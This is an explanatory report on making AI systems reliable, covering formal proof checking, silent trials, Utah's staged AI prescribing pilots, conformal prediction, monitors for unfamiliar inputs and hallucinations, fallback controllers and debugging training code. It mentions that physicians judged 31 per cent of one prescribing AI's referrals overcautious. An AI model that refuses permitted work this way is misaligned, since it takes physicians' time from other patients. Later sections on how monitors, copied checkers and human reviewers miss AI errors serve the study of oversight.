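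Their clearest measurement comes from simulations of air flowing around aircraft, which often fail because the calculation never settles on a stable result. On aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of simulations that settled rose from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent (74 of 100 single attempts). This figure can't be compared with the error rates of CPUNeSy or Amazon's system, because a calculation can settle on a result that doesn't match the real air flow.

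Grosvenor and colleagues work for the company that makes GURU, and they acknowledge that its applications differ in maturity. The evidence is strongest for air-flow simulation and space operations, while several mechanisms for controlling a nuclear reactor are still research targets. Separating these roles is sensible where a validated reference exists, but a benefits office, for example, has no equation for checking whether a claimant's circumstances meet the legal requirements.

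### Proofs of statements that are already formal

AI has achieved its strongest checked results where the question is already in a formal language and needs no translation. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a relatively small program, checks every step and rejects any argument with a faulty one, however many mistakes the AI makes while searching for a proof.

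On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read, but the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

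The community also confirmed that the proof established the right statement. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year before the proof existed. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement. People therefore had to understand only the short statement and the definitions behind it, and the computer could check the 17 million lines.

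Independent checkers are necessary because a kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel had failed to check part of a definition (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A slightly outdated version of the main independent checker also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Lean now comes with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One has a mathematical proof that its checking method is consistent, though the software used to build it could still have bugs.

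A proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but will never accept a proof of it. Of 290 mathematical papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

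The formal proof may also differ from the argument written for human readers. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, which they describe in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true, but a similar one would matter in a benefits case, where the claimant needs the decision letter to give the actual reasons for the decision.

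Software is also formal, so it is well suited to proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the work produced 180 million lines of proof and uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

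The properties are narrow. A typical proof shows that a test program built from the library, running one task at a time on a particular type of chip, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits, it rules out a class of failures, which no number of ordinary tests could do. But it doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the library does its job correctly, so a library that displayed every X-ray as its mirror image could pass. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes the specification, meaning the choice of what to prove and under which assumptions.

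### Why medicine and law are harder

Medical decisions depend on facts that someone has to find out, such as whether a patient has a fever, whereas a mathematical concept such as a prime number can be defined completely. In CPUNeSy's medical test, all 55 calculators gave the right result for every question when they received the right inputs, so all the remaining errors came from misreading the notes. An error becomes more likely the more facts a decision needs, as with the 130 inputs of COMPAS. The notes may also be wrong, and neither the model nor the solver can detect that from the text alone.

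Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend that a neural network pass each output to the solver with a measure of uncertainty and a record of its source, and that it be able to report "unknown". In the housing example, an unclear note about the daughter would then leave the case undecided, because the solver would receive "unknown" instead of a "true" or "false" that hides the doubt.

Rules in medicine and law also contain terms that need judgement. A nineteen-year-old who lives at home and works part time may or may not be a "dependent child", and no solver can settle that from the term alone. Even rules that look exact can be unclear. The airline's policy allows a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't specify whether passengers who waited and then travelled qualify. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a paper on translating requirements into temporal logic, removed 48 per cent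 of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Its biggest obstacle with driving law was a formal vocabulary that lacked terms the law uses.

Translating a requirement more than once can expose some of this ambiguity. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this for medical devices, treating disagreement between the translations as a sign that the wording is unclear. The manufacturer can then rewrite the requirement before building anything.

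Some parts of a policy are precise enough for a solver, such as income limits, deadlines and the way exceptions interact. A caseworker can decide the rest, such as whether a nineteen-year-old is dependent, and enter each answer as a fact under their own name. If the claimant appeals, the tribunal can then see which parts of the decision were calculated and which were the caseworker's judgement.

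## Catching errors on live cases

No test before release covers every case a system will meet, so hospitals and other users also need ways to catch errors on live cases. They can run the model without acting on its outputs, release it in stages, let it decline doubtful cases, or have something else check its decisions.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the people treating them don't see the predictions. The procedure has four steps:

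1. The hospital connects the model to its live data and fixes the version and the alert threshold.
2. Software stores a prediction for each new patient, while doctors treat the patient as usual.
3. Once the outcomes are known, researchers compare them with the predictions.
4. The researchers look for the causes of the errors, change the model if necessary, and repeat the trial with new patients.

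Hiding the predictions from doctors keeps the comparison fair, because a correct warning would look like a false alarm if doctors acted on it and prevented the illness.

A sepsis model from the US software company Epic shows why hospitals should test a model on their own patients. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12 per cent) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

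A silent trial can find such a problem before anyone relies on the model. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe one at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their neural network used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original dataset but 0.50, no better than chance, on 523 kidneys from new patients. It flagged all 523 as needing surgery.

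The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had a blocked right kidney. Giving the network each child's age and whether the kidney was the left or right one raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and they still looked different after the same cropping and normalisation. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the network read them raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The error was silent because the software had run normally and produced a prediction for every image.

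At the original alert threshold, the repaired network still flagged about two thirds of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. Kwong and colleagues retrained it with the new cases and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The retrained network found 97 per cent of the kidneys that needed surgery and correctly cleared 54 per cent of the others.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out that the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If 1 per cent of patients have the outcome, a hospital needs about 3,000 patients to see 30 cases. A trial of hospital stays can be fairly quick. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London collected predictions for 1,052 admissions in six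 months of 2024. In Amsterdam, a model described in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* runs silently every morning on that day's heart outpatients. It predicts unplanned admission or death within two years, so researchers must wait two years to check a prediction fully.

Silent trials can't show how doctors will respond to the model or whether patients will benefit. They also share the weaknesses of their test oracle. In Toronto, a prediction counted as right if surgeons eventually operated, so the trial couldn't identify unnecessary operations. Evidence on patient outcomes is rare. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US medical regulator, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials. Only three had evidence on outcomes such as death or readmission.

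Silent trials are not yet a standard requirement. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to develop guidance for them, wants hospitals to be required to run one before adopting an AI tool, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

### Utah's staged release

After a silent trial, a developer can let the model affect a few cases under close review and then relax the review. Utah is trying this with an AI that prescribes acne treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported the approval in October. Adult patients of the company, Nolla Health, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI then proposes a treatment. *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) describes the stages.

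| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription beforehand | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | not stated |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as "the next approximately 500 patients", which would make 600 in total.)

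If physicians reject none of the AI's first 100 prescriptions, the 3/n bound puts their true rejection rate below 3 per cent. But the company can also advance with five rejections in 100, in which case the true rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. An AI with a true rejection rate of 10 per cent would still have about a 6 per cent chance of meeting the 95 per cent target.

The absence of serious harm in the first stage is weak evidence that the AI alone is safe, because two physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches the patient. Only the second stage tests the AI without them. If it covers 400 patients and none is seriously harmed, the bound on the rate of serious harm is 0.75 per cent. A harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would have a 67 per cent chance of not appearing. Some side effects may also take longer than eight weeks to develop.

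The third stage can miss rare errors too. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong, a 10 per cent sample has about a 59 per cent chance of containing none of the five (0.9⁵). Reviewing every reported side effect helps catch errors that patients notice, but not a prescription that simply doesn't work.

Acne is a sensible condition to start with, since most errors will do little damage. KSL reports the company's claim that it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but gives no error rate for them. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement. It bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

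Utah has already published results for an earlier pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10 per cent of the rest, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If all 250 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2 per cent.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. A second physician looked at the disagreements, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

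The second figure could not be lower than the first, because the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. The choice of measure can decide whether a system passes, since Doctronic would miss the target set for the acne pilot at 91 per cent and meet it at 97 per cent. A physician's verdict is also an imperfect standard. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so some disagreements may reflect differences between doctors rather than errors by the AI.

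The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. In an early update, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. If it did, the 91 per cent figure would describe a system no longer in use, and reviewers would need to start counting again. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello similarly warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after approval without the same scrutiny.

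### Regulatory sandboxes

Both Utah pilots take place in a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator supervises a product that existing rules might not allow. The Utah Office of AI Policy has to work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant relief from those rules, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also provides for sandboxes, but they offer less freedom from the rules. A company agrees on a plan with a national authority, develops or tests its system under supervision, and gets advice on how to meet the Act's requirements. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. A company that follows the plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. The authority can stop the testing if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

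The Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to several parts of the Act's timetable, so that date is not a good guide to how many are open. Sandboxes can improve reliability indirectly, because they let a regulator see failures the company might otherwise keep private and require reviews like those in Utah.

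### Declining doubtful cases

A model in use can abstain from deciding the cases it is most likely to get wrong. The simplest method is to set a confidence threshold and have the model decide only the cases that meet it. The share of cases it decides is called coverage.

Suppose a triage model gets 50 of 1,000 patients wrong, and most of its errors have low confidence.

| Confidence needed to decide | Coverage | Errors among decided cases | Error rate |
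|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 (100%) | 50 | 5.0% |
| 70% | 850 (85%) | 25 | 2.9% |
| 90% | 600 (60%) | 6 | 1.0% |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 90 per cent sends another 250 patients to a nurse and prevents 19 errors, if the nurse gets them all right. That is about 13 reviews per error. Sending the remaining 600 patients as well would take 100 reviews for each further error prevented. A hospital that considers an error as costly as 50 reviews should therefore choose the 90 per cent threshold and let the model decide those 600. In general, a model should decline a case if

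probability of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

The rule needs good calibration and the threshold needs good discrimination, which most of the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks lacked.

A model can also decline too many cases. Physicians judged 31 per cent of the referrals from Doctronic's AI overcautious, or about 9 per cent of all requests. Utah's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system, TechTarget reports, but every unnecessary referral takes a physician's time away from other patients.

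### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. This guarantee does not depend on the model's probabilities being correct. A confidence threshold does not guarantee an error rate.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to several diagnoses, and a hospital wants a set of these diagnoses that leaves out the right one in at most 10 per cent of cases.

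1. The hospital collects 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the developers didn't use for training.
2. For each case, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right diagnosis. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, it calculates the score that each diagnosis would have if it were right, and keeps every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

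The position of the threshold comes from the formula

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of past cases, α is the error allowance, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

If the model gives a new patient a 70 per cent chance of pneumonia, 20 per cent of bronchitis and 10 per cent of heart failure, the three scores are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis, because their scores are below it. The hospital could let the model decide only when the set contains a single diagnosis, and send patients like this one to a doctor.

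The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 past ones. The score of the patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. A poor model still satisfies the guarantee, but its sets are larger and therefore less useful.

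The 90 per cent is an average over patients. If 90 per cent of patients are adults and the sets are right for 95 per cent of them, the sets could be right for only 45 per cent of infants and still reach the average:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The hospital can calculate a separate threshold for infants if it has enough infant cases. With nine cases, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. If there are only eight, the threshold would have to be a ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the set must include every possible diagnosis.

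Patients who receive a single diagnosis aren't guaranteed a 90 per cent chance that it is right. Out of 1,000 patients, about 100 will have sets of possible diagnoses that miss the right one. If 500 patients have single-diagnosis sets and all the misses fall among them, 20 per cent of the model's own decisions are wrong. The hospital should measure the error rate for single-diagnosis cases separately.

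The guarantee is also an average over possible groups of past cases. With a particular group of 99, the true success rate typically differs from 90 per cent by about three percentage points. Using more past cases reduces this variation.

The argument about ranks no longer holds under distribution shift. If a new scanner raises the scores of correct diagnoses so that only 70 per cent fall below 0.85, the sets will miss the other 30 per cent. The method doesn't detect this by itself. Some versions adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive, but this helps little if outcomes take two years.

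### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and fabricated answers

A monitor can instead check whether an input resembles the training data. In Toronto, a simple check of file formats could have stopped the images before they reached the network. More complex monitors use the network itself, for example by measuring how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images, or by treating low confidence as a sign that the image is unlike the training data.

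These monitors can fail on inputs that people would immediately see as odd. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on familiar categories can't be expected to recognise unfamiliar ones. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, because it has learned only the features that separate the two.

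Even an accurate monitor raises many false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 X-rays are unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of ordinary ones. It will raise about 509 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are real. Staff who find that 98 per cent of alarms are false may stop checking the flagged images carefully.

Language models need a different kind of monitor because they can invent facts in response to quite ordinary questions. One approach is to ask the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning and calculate

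semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. If ten answers all name the same drug dose, the entropy is 0. If five name one dose, three another and two a third, it is about 1.03, and the monitor can flag the answer. It misses a false dose that the model repeats every time.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested a method that needs less computation. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. This is good enough to direct a reader's attention to doubtful passages. But in about one in ten pairs of a true and an invented item, the classifier would rate the true one as more likely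 to be invented, so an unflagged citation in a medical report still needs checking. The classifier also needs access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a model usually doesn't have. Requiring two readings to agree, as CPUNeSy does, needs no such access but leaves more questions for people to answer.

### A simple controller that takes over

Zheng and colleagues recommend a design called Simplex for the automatic fallback that a car or an aircraft needs. A learned controller operates the vehicle, a monitor tracks the vehicle's state, and a simpler controller takes over if the monitor detects danger. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simpler controller, which is much easier than verifying a neural network.

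The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose the simple controller can only brake in a straight line. The distance it needs is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 2 + 25 = 27 metres. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car may travel another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch at 29 metres. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, it must switch at 54. An engineer who assumes a dry road can have a flawless proof and a car that hits the obstacle.

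A larger margin reduces performance, because the simple controller then brakes in situations that the learned controller would have handled. Sudden braking can itself be dangerous on a busy road.

Aviation provides good evidence that automatic takeover can work. In 2014, the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in its F-16 fighters. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to pass the last point at which it can avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up sharply and then returns control to the pilot. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

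In the F-16, the complex controller is a human pilot, so this record is evidence for the takeover mechanism but not for any particular way of combining it with a neural network. The task also suits automatic takeover unusually well, because the map shows the ground in advance and climbing is nearly always safe. A car's monitor must detect pedestrians with sensors, and if it relies on the same camera network as the learned controller, it won't brake for a pedestrian the network misses. A separate sensor such as radar makes this failure less likely.

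### Why a second copy is a weak check

Developers often use a second language model to check the first. Suppose each gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, so the first makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, the second would also be wrong on only 5 per cent of those 50, leaving two or three undetected. If the second is a copy of the first and repeats 40 of the errors, those 40 remain undetected.

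Copies of a model share the same training data and weights, so they shouldn't be assumed to fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. They conclude that engineers can't simply multiply the agents' failure rates to get the chance that all of them fail, as they might for unrelated parts of a machine.

A model from another company may not be independent enough either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same company, but the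 larger and more accurate models also shared many errors across companies. As models improve, disagreement between them may therefore become a less useful warning of errors.

A second copy of the model catches errors that vary from run to run, such as a misread number. For consistent errors, the checker needs a different source of information, because another language model that reads the same ambiguous note may misread it in the same way. For example, a calculator can check a drug dose, and a pharmacy record can confirm what the patient takes.

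### Human reviewers who agree too easily

All these methods send some cases to a person, who may accept a wrong output because it came from a machine. Psychologists call this automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

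| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. The right and wrong suggestions accompanied different X-rays, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap in accuracy. The gap is still large enough that a doctor's approval is weak evidence that an AI's suggestion is correct. Showing reviewers how the model works may not help, since people who saw a simple formula for apartment prices were often worse at correcting its errors.

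In Utah's acne pilot, two physicians review each of the first 100 prescriptions independently of each other, but if both see the AI's choice before making their own, they may both be drawn towards the same mistake. Agreement of 95 per cent could then mean that the AI prescribes well or that the physicians defer to it. Asking them to choose a treatment before they see the AI's would distinguish between these explanations, but it would take more of their time.

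Once a system is in routine use, its operator can also measure reviewers' attention by adding errors on purpose. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage. A hospital could mix 50 prescriptions with known errors into its doctors' review queue and block them from reaching any patient. If the doctors catch only 30, review misses about 40 per cent of such errors, and the number of errors reported from real cases is probably too low.

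## Debugging the code that trains and serves models

A reviewer or a monitor can stop a wrong output, but the fault that caused it may be in the software that trained the model or runs it for users. Engineers can check this software directly, often before the model makes any decisions. Faults are hard to find because training usually continues despite them. An algorithm that adjusts millions of weights will reduce the model's error somewhat even if part of the program is wrong, so the result is often a model that works, but less well than it should.

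### Typical faults

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum discussions and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners for *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They sorted 375 faults into 92 narrow categories. The interviews supplied 226 of the faults, and 27 of the categories came up only there, so public bug reports alone would miss some kinds of fault. Some faults occur even when the code has no bugs, because someone chose a bad value for a setting such as the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) or trained the network on an unbalanced set of cases.

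Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, studied only silent errors in training and collected 88 with known causes. The developers' own code caused 32 per cent. Frameworks such as PyTorch, the shared libraries of training routines that most developers build on, caused another 32 per cent. Mathematical operations and hardware caused 12 per cent each, and compilers caused 8 per cent. The researchers picked well-documented cases, so these shares may not match those of silent errors in general.

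Forgetting to clear the gradients is a typical mistake in a developer's own code. The program doesn't crash, and the model still learns something. A weight's gradient measures how the error would change if the weight changed slightly, and training uses it to decide which way to move the weight. PyTorch adds each new gradient to a running total unless the program clears it. If the gradients at three steps are 2, −1 and −1, a program that never clears them uses 2, 1 and 0, so the second adjustment goes in the wrong direction.

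Silent errors are common in frameworks too. As Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Plumbline*, an earlier study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks found that 24.3 per cent gave wrong results without a crash.

### Ten days of diverging copies

In 2022 the AI company Hugging Face spent three and a half months training the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 processors. The model was too large for one processor, so the developers split its big layers across several. Each processor kept a full copy of some small layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The copies of each small layer had to stay identical because they represented a single layer.

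The training used gradient clipping, which scales down very large gradients so that one unusual group of examples can't change the weights too much. A bug in DeepSpeed, a framework for training on many processors, caused clipping to work only on the first processor for these copied layers. Suppose a weight is 1.00 in every copy, its gradient is 4, clipping reduces this to 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. The first copy moves to 0.99 and the others to 0.96. Later steps can increase the difference.

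Training did not crash, and the loss looked normal. The divergence would show only when the developers merged the copies into one file. They discovered it after ten days, while investigating another error, and needed nine more days to merge the weights and limit the damage. Ten days on 384 processors is about 92,000 processor-hours.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging the diverged copies raised the model's loss on test data by 2.7 per cent after 2,000 steps and by 4.7 per cent after 4,000. A test before release would have measured the merged model's accuracy correctly, but developers could not have told from the figure that the same training should have produced a better model.

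### Rules over training symptoms

One kind of debugging tool monitors numbers during training and compares them with fixed thresholds. *DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that checks for eight symptoms. For example, it reports a vanishing gradient if the average size of the gradients falls below 0.0000001, and a stalled loss if the loss is no lower than its average over the previous five steps. A decision tree then maps the symptom to a likely cause and a suggested change. UMLAUT, an older tool, combines monitoring with ten rules of thumb about data, architecture and settings. AutoTrainer also tries out repairs from a fixed list.

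Wardat and colleagues ran these tools on a network from the programming forum Stack Overflow that was meant to answer a yes-or-no question but gave bad results. Its last step was the softmax function, which turns scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The network had only one output, so the sum had a single term and the probability was e^z / e^z = 1, whatever the input. A triage network with this fault would give every patient a 100% probability of being urgent. Training can't correct the fault, because changing the weights doesn't change the probability. The right function is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which RiskSLIM also uses to turn points into a risk.

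| Tool | Time | Report |
|---|---|---|
| UMLAUT | 105 seconds | No problem |
| DeepLocalize | 2 seconds | Numerical error in the weight updates of layer 7 |
| AutoTrainer | 496 seconds | Too many inactive units; none of its repairs worked |
| DeepDiagnosis | 35 seconds | Numerical error in layer 7; change the function at layer 8 |

Only DeepDiagnosis pointed to the softmax. But its developers chose the example, and independent results for this kind of tool are much weaker. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared several such tools on a benchmark of injected and real faults. No tool averaged more than 0.31 for recall (the share of known faults it identified) or 0.23 for precision (the share of its reports that were right).

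Part of the problem was the answer key, as in tau-bench. A network that learns too slowly may improve with a higher learning rate or a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), but the key listed only one fix. Kim and colleagues searched for other changes that worked at least as well, and counting these as correct raised the best recall to 0.61.

The language model GPT-4 reached a recall of 0.91 when the researchers asked it to list possible causes. This is a large lead for a model from 2023, and current models are much stronger. However, recall alone can make a long list look better than it is, since a tool that named every possible fault would score 1. The researchers also matched GPT-4's written answers to fault types by hand, and some of the real faults may have been in its training data.

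GPT-4 again did best, and fixed lists of repairs did poorly. Changing settings at random often worked better than AutoTrainer. This may be because AutoTrainer applies each repair to the already damaged network and continues training, whereas restarting training from scratch would remove the effects of the fault.

The tools in this group would probably miss the BLOOM bug, because it did not show up in the loss. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, three tools that monitor loss and similar signals all failed to detect it.

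### Checks before training starts

Some faults are visible before the first real training run. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, describes a library of 18 checks that need only a model and one batch, a small group of cases that the network processes together. A full run typically takes about a second. The checks include the following:

- One training step must change every weight that is supposed to learn.
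- An untrained classifier should start with a loss close to ln C, where C is the number of classes, because it can only guess. For ten classes this is 2.3, and a much higher loss means that the network is confident without reason.
- Replacing one case in the batch must not change the outputs for the others.

Replacing a case exposed a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the public library timm. GCViT divides each image into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole image. With two images, A and B, and two windows each, the windows come in the order A, A, B, B. The code supplied the summaries in the order A, B, A, B, so one window of each image received the other image's summary. The loss and accuracy curves don't reveal the bug, but in Gwardys's test, the network's raw scores changed by up to 0.01 depending on the batch, compared with an average size of 0.21. In a hospital, a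 bug like this would make the score for one patient's X-ray depend on the other X-rays the computer processed with it.

To measure how many bugs the library catches, Gwardys injected 17 kinds of silent bug into working models. He then froze the software and repeated the test on 191 models from families he had not used to develop it. The library detected 78 per cent of 2,561 injected bugs. A tool that monitors training symptoms detected 48 per cent, and the checks in an older library, torchtest, detected 40 per cent.

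The library also reported failures in 11 of the 191 unmodified models. Over three runs with different random numbers, the total was 14. Gwardys judged eight of these reports correct and five false, and attributed the last to his reduced version of the model. Some of the correct reports were for models that ignored the input marking which parts of a text were padding.

### Why injected bugs flatter a tool

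Gwardys also checked how many real bugs the library could detect in two independent collections. One contains 28 reproduced problems from Stack Overflow, and the other 18 of the silent errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced.

| Collection | Cases | Silent bugs | Within reach | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 28 | 9 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 18 | 18 | 3 | 2 of 2 tested |

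The figure of 3 in 28 understates the library's usefulness, because 13 of the problems crashed the program, which is noticeable without a tool, and six were questions rather than bugs. But even among the silent bugs, the library could in principle detect only 6 of 27 (22 per cent). If it caught 78 per cent of the detectable bugs, it would find about 17 per cent of all silent bugs like these (0.22 × 0.78).

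The gap exists mainly because injected bugs and real bugs are often in different places. An automatic procedure for injecting bugs has to work on any model, so it mostly alters the model, its loss or its optimiser, which are the parts torchtest2 examines. One real program in the Stack Overflow collection shuffled the inputs and their labels separately, so the labels no longer belonged to the right cases. Other bugs lost data as it moved between processors. The tool also cannot catch the BLOOM bug, which appears only when several processors are used.

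Gwardys injected bugs into models and counted an alarm only if the tool didn't also raise it on the healthy copy of the same model, which is the fair way to compare tools. A developer with a new model has no healthy copy for comparison. Since 23 per cent of the unmodified models received at least a warning, the developer must work out whether each warning matters.

Injected bugs are still useful for comparing tools on the same faults, and they can resemble real bugs. One of the detected Stack Overflow bugs applied log-softmax to a single output, which always gives 0, much like the network that always gave 1. But a tool's detection rate on injected bugs is weak evidence of its detection rate on real ones unless the two kinds occur in the same places.

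### Invariants inferred from working programs

TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang and colleagues built, learns what correct training looks like from programs that work. It looks for training invariants, properties that must hold at every step of a correct run. For BLOOM, one invariant is that all copies of an unsplit layer have the same weights. The tool infers such rules as follows:

1. An engineer runs example programs without known bugs, such as official tutorials, while TrainCheck records function calls and the state of the model.
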